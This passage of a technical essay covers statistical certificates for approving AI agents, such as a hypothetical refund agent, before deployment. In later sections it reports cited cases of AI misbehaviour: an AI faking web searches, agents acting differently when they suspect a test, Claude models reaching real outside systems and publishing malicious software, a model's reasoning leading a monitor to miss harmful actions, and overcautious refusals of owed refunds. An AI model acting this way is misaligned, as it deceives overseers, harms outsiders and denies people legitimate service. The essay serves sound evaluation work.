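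Mulumudi and colleagues apply the Wasserstein distance to the conditions that produce the costs. If changing a condition by one unit changes the cost by at most L, then shifting the distribution of conditions by a distance W changes the CVaR by at most LW/α. (They print the factor as 1/(1 − α), which belongs to the other convention for α.) An engineer could then state the shift in terms of friction or payload, which may be easier to measure than costs. But L is hard to find. A slightly more slippery floor can make a walking robot fall, and for a language-model agent it isn't even clear how to measure the distance between two requests.

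The table shows how the money channel's bound changes with the difference between test and deployment that the tester allows for. The betting bound uses c = 0, except in the tenfold row, where c = 0.5.

| Allowed difference between test and deployment | DKW bound | Betting bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 0.171 |
| Wasserstein distance of 0.001 | 0.414 | 0.181 |
| κ of 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.271 |
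| Any outcome up to twice as likely | 0.698 | 0.342 |
| Any outcome up to twice as likely, then κ of 0.01 | 0.798 | 0.442 |
| Any outcome up to ten times as likely | vacuous | 0.650 |

### Where could κ come from?

Vincent and colleagues say that choosing κ depends on the problem and may be difficult. A tester who has rollouts from deployment conditions does better to compute the certificate from them directly than to choose κ by comparing their costs with those from the test.

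Let Ĝ be the observed distribution of the real costs. An upper limit on κ must be at least the largest observed gap between F̂ and Ĝ, plus an allowance for sampling error. Lowering F̂ by that much puts it below the curve the tester would get from the real rollouts alone. A lower curve means a higher CVaR, so estimating κ can never give a tighter DKW bound than using the real rollouts directly. Estimating G to within 0.01 also takes about 15,000 real rollouts at δ = 0.05, while the betting bound can certify the money channel from 200 if costs are in the usual proportions.

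A measured κ is more useful when it comes from another source. The shop might compare test and production costs for the previous version of its agent and assume that the new version's gap is no larger. That assumption depends on a judgement about how similar the versions are, and it could easily be wrong if the new agent has new tools or a new underlying model.

The shop can also monitor requests before the new agent handles any. Suppose 15 of 1,000 recent requests are of a kind that the test didn't include, and the rest match the test. With an error probability of 0.025, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of requests of a new kind is about 2.5%, so κ is at most 0.025. With the remaining error probability of 0.025, the betting bound on the test CVaR is 0.178. Adding κ/α gives about 0.43, so the money channel passes with 95% confidence. As with the gate, a shop that only wants a decision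 needs no further correction for the number of channels.

If nobody can justify a value for κ, the tester can report how much shift the certificate tolerates. For the money channel, the tolerance is α times the margin between the bound and the limit, or 0.0279 for the betting bound and 0.0046 for the DKW bound. The same 95% confidence covers every κ up to that value, because all of these guarantees follow from one bound on the test CVaR. For an agent with four channels, the smallest margin determines the tolerance. The shop's managers can then decide whether up to 2.8% of requests could plausibly go from harmless to disastrous.

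### Using simulated and real runs together

Tests of physical robots often combine many cheap simulated runs with a few expensive real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the simulator's error from pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, under the same conditions. Their starting point is

mean real score = mean simulated score + mean difference between real and simulated scores.

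The simplest version of their method, SureSim, bounds the two terms on the right separately and splits the error probability between them. Of a total of 0.1, it assigns 0.09 to the difference, which is estimated from few pairs, and 0.01 to the simulated mean, which is estimated from many runs. Their main version combines both terms into a single average, so it needs no split, and it gives narrower intervals in most of their tests.

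They tested it on a robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 paired tests and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% interval for one policy's mean score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone. By their measure of hardware trials saved, matching the narrower interval without a simulator would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for this policy. For a second policy, a correlation of 0.59 saved over 20%, and a correlation near zero saved nothing.

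Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores have equal variance, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. This is hard to achieve when harms are rare, because the simulator has to predict which episodes go wrong. A simulated refund agent that makes mistakes as often as the real one, but on unrelated requests, would widen the interval.

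The guarantee also requires the additional simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones. No suitable collection existed, so Badithela and colleagues took objects from another library and removed those that didn't resemble the real ones. Strictly, then, the guarantee doesn't apply to these results. The team checked coverage separately by using one simulator as a stand-in for reality.

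SureSim bounds a mean, but a tester can also use it to bound CVaR by applying it to the excess over a fixed c, dividing the result by α and adding c. Dividing by α widens the margin of error. An interval 0.16 wide extends about 0.08 above its centre, and this margin becomes 0.8 at α = 0.1, so 60 pairs would be far too few for a task with such variable scores.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a bank of simulators only to set the stakes in a betting bound, so it needs no pairs, no κ and no estimate of the gap. Before each real run, the method averages the simulators' predicted means and variances, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier real runs well. The gambler sets a stake from these averages, and only the real outcome changes the gambler's money. The bound is valid however bad the simulators are, because the stake is fixed before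 the outcome.

The tests covered artificial data and three robots: a wheeled manipulator, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The method's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower when there were at most 30 real runs. These averages don't isolate the gain over an ordinary betting bound. The method also did well when generic probability distributions replaced models of the robot as simulators, which suggests that rough guesses at the mean and variance are often enough. On the refund agent's money channel, even the best stake chosen in hindsight lowers the bound only from 0.171 to 0.168, so a perfect simulator would hardly help there.

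A method that is valid for every simulator also needs a minimum number of real rollouts. An agent that incurs the maximum cost in slightly more than 4.5% of real rollouts has a CVaR above 0.45, yet it has a more than 5% chance of completing 65 of them without any cost. Certifying the shop's limit therefore takes at least 66 real rollouts, whatever the simulator. A tester who trusts a value of κ can certify the agent with no real rollouts, but then could not tell from the data if κ was too small.

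## Which claims of feasibility does a passed certificate support?

If the refund agent passes the gate, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that this frozen agent's measured CVaR is at most 0.45 on all four channels for requests like those in the test. The 95% means the gate accepts an infeasible agent at most 5% of the time. Any stronger claim needs an assumption that the held-out rollouts can't establish.

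| Claim about the agent | What the claim needs beyond the pass |
|---|---|
| Its measured CVaR is within the limits for requests like those in the test, at 95% confidence | Nothing, if the rollouts were independent and the largest possible cost was right |
| The same is true for next month's requests | A justified limit on how far requests and costs will shift |
| It is feasible with probability 95% | A prior probability that such an agent is feasible |
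| The real harm it does is within the limits | A channel for every serious harm, and a limit on scoring errors |
| It behaves in real use as it did in the test | Evidence that it doesn't react to signs of a test |
| It will cause no disaster in a million requests | Evidence about very rare events, far beyond 2,000 rollouts |

### What a 5% error probability means after a pass

A manager whose agent has just passed wants to know the probability that an accepted agent is infeasible. This probability depends on which agents people submit, and it is not equal to δ.

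Suppose half of the submitted agents are infeasible, 5% of those pass, and 30% of the feasible ones pass. Out of 1,000 submissions, 25 infeasible agents and 150 feasible ones pass, so 14% of the accepted agents are infeasible. If nine in ten submissions were infeasible, that share would be 60%. Larger batches reduce the share because more feasible agents pass. If 99% of feasible agents passed, it would fall from 14% to 4.8%.

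These figures apply if infeasible agents pass as often as the guarantee allows, but the DKW bound at α = 0.1 with 2,000 rollouts fails less than once in 10,000 batches. At that rate, at most about one accepted agent in 3,000 would be infeasible in the original example.

An agent that fails the gate may still be feasible. In the same example, 350 feasible agents and 475 infeasible ones fail, so 42% of the agents that fail are feasible.

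To show that an agent is infeasible, the tester needs a lower bound on CVaR that is above the limit. Raising the observed curve by ε, instead of lowering it, gives a lower bound. For the money channel with 2,000 rollouts, this bound is 0.045. The shop could call the agent infeasible if the lower bound on any channel were above the limit of 0.45. This claim does need a correction for four channels, because an error on any one of them could produce it. If the agent neither passes nor is shown to be infeasible, the tester needs more rollouts.

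### Where a probability of feasibility comes from

To calculate the probability that an agent is feasible, a tester needs a prior, which describes what the tester believes before the test. Bayesian methods update the prior with the test results. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, apply this to simulated landings. A landing is safe only if position, speed, pitch and ground contact are all within tolerance, and a controller should land safely at least 95% of the time. The method approves a controller once the probability that it meets this requirement reaches 0.95, and rejects it once that probability falls to 0.05. Otherwise testing continues, for at least 30 and at most 100 rollouts. Of 12 controllers, the method rejected nine, approved one and left two undecided.

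One of the undecided controllers landed safely 95.7% of the time. A tester who only compared that figure with 95% would have approved it, but the probability that its true success rate was at least 95% was only 0.573. That probability depends heavily on the prior. Jiang and Yang treated every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a rate of at least 95% a probability of 5% before the first landing. The rollouts multiplied the odds by about 25. A tester who started with even odds that the rate was at least 95%, and spread the probability evenly within the ranges above and below 95%, would have reached 0.96 from the same landings and approved the controller.

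With a uniform prior, the Bayesian result is numerically close to that of a classical test. After 99 safe landings in 100, the posterior probability that the true safe-landing rate is below 95% is 0.0355, and the exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.0371. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) nevertheless warns that Bayesian and classical confidence have "radically different meanings".

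Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their rule approves inadequate controllers, but we can calculate it for the hardest case, a controller with a success rate just under 95%. The rule approves this controller if its first 58 landings are all safe, or if exactly one of those is unsafe and the next 34 are safe. The total probability is about 7.8%. A single check after 100 landings would approve it only 3.7% of the time, so the excess comes from checking after every landing.

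A prior for the refund agent would have to assign probabilities to every possible cost distribution on four channels, not just to the values of one success rate. This includes distributions with costs that never occurred in the test.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. Suppose the shop holds this belief about unauthorised actions and sees none in 2,000 rollouts. To test the claim that the rate is at most 2 in 1,000, the least favourable prior puts 80% on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and 20% on a rate just above 2 in 1,000. Even with this prior, the claim has a 96.7% probability of being true after the 2,000 rollouts.

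A single failure would invalidate this result, because the least favourable prior could then put the whole 80% on a failure rate of zero. The failure rules out that rate, so the probability of the claim would drop to zero. The assessor would have to add another belief, such as a minimum failure rate.

Dependence between tests is another problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor's initial confidence is too low, a long run without failures eventually reduces it, presumably because the run starts to look like evidence that the tests resemble one another.

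### Rare disasters and long deployments

Suppose again that one request in 10,000 exposes the whole customer database, and that each exposure has the maximum cost on the privacy channel. A batch of 2,000 rollouts has an 82% chance of containing no exposures. They add at most 0.001 to the CVaR, so the agent would probably pass even if the tester knew about them. The shop should still expect about 100 exposures in a million requests.

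The agent in this example can be feasible. A limit of 0.45 on the worst tenth allows up to 4.5% of requests to have the maximum cost, or 45,000 in a million. A shop that can't accept this needs a separate limit on the disaster rate. But 2,000 clean rollouts certify only that the rate is at most 0.15%, which allows about 1,500 disasters in a million requests. The shop would need about 58 million clean rollouts to be 95% confident that the chance of no disasters in a million requests is at least 95%.

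If the shop uses a prior to close this gap, the answer depends heavily on which prior it chooses. Say it saw no disasters in 2,000 rollouts and wants the probability of none in the next million requests. With a uniform prior on the disaster rate, that probability is 0.2%. If the shop puts 50% of the prior on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly, it is over 99.9%. If the shop keeps 50% on zero but puts the rest on the least favourable rate, about 7 in a million, it is 50.4%. The rollouts then add almost nothing, because a disaster at that rate would rarely appear in 2,000 rollouts but would almost certainly occur in a million requests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of this kind.

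Other methods look for rare failures more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to a particular query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce a bad answer to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. These methods can reveal problems that 2,000 ordinary rollouts would miss. But the forecasts assume that a pattern in the tested queries continues beyond them, and the reweighted estimates don't measure which queries people will send.

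Ordinary losses can also accumulate. With refunds of up to $1,000, the betting bound on the money channel's mean cost allows an average loss of about $17 per request, or $17 million over a million requests. Disclosures can accumulate in a way that no single-episode score captures if somebody combines small pieces of data from many conversations into a full customer record.

A single cause may also affect many requests at once. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, a faulty product database makes the agent give every customer the maximum refund. This adds only about 0.01 to the CVaR of a randomly chosen request. But at 3,000 requests a day, the fault costs $3 million in one day, and a test run on a single day would almost certainly miss it. To certify daily losses, the tester would have to count each day as one rollout. Certifying a limit of 0.45 would then take at least 66 days, even if no losses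 occurred.

### Harms without a channel

The money channel counts money wrongly paid but not money wrongly withheld. An agent that refuses every refund therefore gets a perfect score on that channel, and it could pass the gate while denying thousands of customers refunds they are owed.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measures excessive caution as well as unsafe behaviour. It gives six vision-language models household and laboratory tasks in which something in the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. When controlling a simulated robot arm or its text equivalent, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10% of dangerous episodes, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, some for mechanical reasons. A gate with channels only for unsafe actions would not detect the unfinished tasks.

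Some harms are hard to anticipate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) test new OpenAI models by having them answer the next message in real past conversations. They describe "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model. An automated audit of the simulated answers would have found it before release, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. They also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

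A tester can use the same approach by searching an early batch for unexpected harms, adding channels for them, and certifying the agent on a new batch. The tester can't add channels this way for harms that didn't occur in the early batch.

### When an automated judge does the scoring

Someone has to decide whether the agent disclosed private data, and with thousands of rollouts that is often another language model. The certificate then limits the CVaR of the judge's score S instead of the true cost X. If both lie between 0 and 1,

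CVaR_α(X) ≤ CVaR_α(S) + E[(X − S)+]/α.

This bound follows from the formula for CVaR as a minimum over c because, for any c, X exceeds c by at most as much as S does, plus the amount by which the judge underscored the episode. Overscoring only loosens the bound.

The tester can limit the last term by having people score a random sample of the rollouts. Suppose the money channel's costs come from a judge, and the tester gives each of the two terms an error probability of 0.025. The betting bound on the judge's score is then 0.178. If people find no underscored episode among 300, the underscoring rate is at most 1.22%, which adds 0.122 to the bound. The total is 0.300, which is within the limit. A sample of 134 human-scored rollouts would also have been enough. The DKW bound leaves much less room, so the tester would need about 2,260, which is more than the number of rollouts.

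A high rate of agreement can be misleading here. Alt checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 48. What matters for a certificate is missed harm, and in tasks that contained a hazard, all 33 verdicts of "safe" in the sample were right. But 33 correct verdicts are consistent with an error rate of up to 8.7% at 95% confidence. At α = 0.1, errors that frequent could add 0.87 to the CVaR. (Alt scored the robot-control episodes from the simulator's state, without a judge.)

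If each rollout either fails or doesn't, the tester can correct the failure rate directly. Let r be the share of rollouts that the judge flags, s the share of real failures that it catches, and f the share of harmless rollouts that it wrongly flags. The true failure rate is then

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

If a judge flags 1% of rollouts, catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless rollouts, correcting for its errors gives a failure rate of 1.34%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction of this type, with intervals that allow for sampling error in both the test data and the human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a test that controls false acceptance with an imperfect judge and becomes stricter when human labels are scarce. In experiments in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals never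 contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased.

Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge against human labels therefore measures its agreement with people, not its accuracy. Chen and colleagues use a human-rated loss, so their guarantee holds however poorly machine scores match it, but people have to rate every reply used for calibration.

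### Changes to the agent and its users

A certificate covers the whole policy, including the model's instructions, tools and permissions, so a certificate for a chatbot can't cover the same model once it can act. In Alt's results, 14% of episodes were unsafe when the models answered questions about what a robot should do, compared with 47% when they controlled a simulated arm in the same tasks. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 80%. Three of the six models showed no measurable increase, and there were only eleven tasks, so the size of the effect for another agent is hard to predict.

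Behaviour can change after release even without a new model. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models. For the median kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The team's forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was an exception. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. A confidence interval for sampling error would not have covered this gap, which arose mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product.

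Users also adapt to the agent. Alt scripted an operator who repeated a refused request up to three times without giving new information about the danger. This pressure accounted for 41% of unsafe episodes, which a test in which users accepted the first refusal would have missed. Fraudsters could similarly share a message that reliably wins a full refund. If more than about 2.8% of requests used it, the money channel's betting certificate would no longer be enough.

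*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that evaluations based on past data can become outdated when an agent interacts with an open and changing set of other agents. The simplest remedy is to test again. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bayesian methods that carry over some evidence from before a change, but they assume the change was an improvement, which isn't safe to assume for a retrained language model.

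### Agents that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. When one transcript of each kind was compared, the models scored the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Williams and colleagues found a larger contrast with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of transcripts from real use.

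This matters for a certificate if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. In Alt's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed such a suspicion, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, but if it did, an agent that suspected every test and no real request would fail 15 percentage points more often after release. κ would then be at least 0.15, more than α = 0.1, and any bound that allowed for κ would be vacuous. More rollouts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the agent would recognise those as tests too.

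Two experiments provide some causal evidence that test awareness changes a model's behavior. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B. Thoughts about a test of its abilities tended to make it comply with more requests, and those about a safety test with fewer. Ten of the 11 inserted thoughts had the predicted effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios.

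The effect isn't universal. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness did not increase self-preserving answers in either model tested. Visible reasoning can't establish whether the effect occurs in a particular agent, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. In tests that Williams and colleagues built from real conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Realistic tests are harder to build for dangerous tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models probably don't yet do many high-stakes tasks in practice, so a capable model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

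### A test environment that was not isolated

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes seven runs of cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

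A certificate based on these exercises would have specified the wrong distribution of episodes, and it might well have included no measure of harm to outsiders. A modest sample would probably not have revealed the mistake. Anthropic found six of the seven runs by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a random sample of 2,000 of those would have had a 92% chance of including none of the six. The runs also weren't independent, since one partner had built all the exercises and four of the runs attacked the same target.

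In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment instead concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the targets were real systems.

Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. Suspecting a simulation seems to have made these models behave worse, the opposite of the pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A tester therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes an agent look safer. The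 percentages aren't estimates for real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The incident also shows that a judge's error rate can depend on the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A tester should therefore check a judge against human labels on rollouts of the agent under test, not an earlier one.

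### What the certificate is still good for

A gate can reject bad agents even if nobody can justify the extra premises. An agent that causes the maximum harm on a tenth of ordinary test requests has a CVaR of 1 and will almost certainly fail. A shop would need a very good reason to expect such an agent to do better with real customers.

A pass can support a wider safety argument, with other safeguards, such as payment limits and access controls, covering what the test can't. The shop can also release the agent in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a scheme for self-driving cars that limits exposure at first and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. If the refund agent handles 10,000 requests in its first stage instead of a million, a disaster that occurs in 1 in 10,000 requests should happen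 about once instead of 100 times.

Readers can judge such an argument only if the test report states its premises. For the refund agent, the report should include the following.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model version, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, and the date the tester froze them |
| Requests | Where they came from, how the tester sampled them, and how many were repeats or shared a cause |
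| Environment | What was real or simulated, and how the tester checked |
| Channels | Definitions, limits, largest possible costs, any clipping, and known harms with no channel |
| Scoring | The judge and its version, the number of human labels, and the rate of missed harm |
| Method | The bound, α and δ, and any values of c or the stake, all fixed before the test |
| Results | Number of rollouts, and the sample CVaR and upper bound for each channel |
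| Selection | How many agents or versions the tester tried, including failures |
| Deployment | Expected number of requests, the shift the certificate tolerates, and the upper bound on the disaster rate |
| Test awareness | How often the agent identifies test requests and real requests as tests |
| Expiry | Which changes to the agent or its use require a new test |

Williams and colleagues also freeze their scoring method before release and apply it to real conversations afterwards. The shop could do the same with a random sample of live requests and compute a lower bound on the money channel's CVaR. If that bound were above the certified 0.171, either one of the two bounds had failed by chance or the live requests no longer matched the test.
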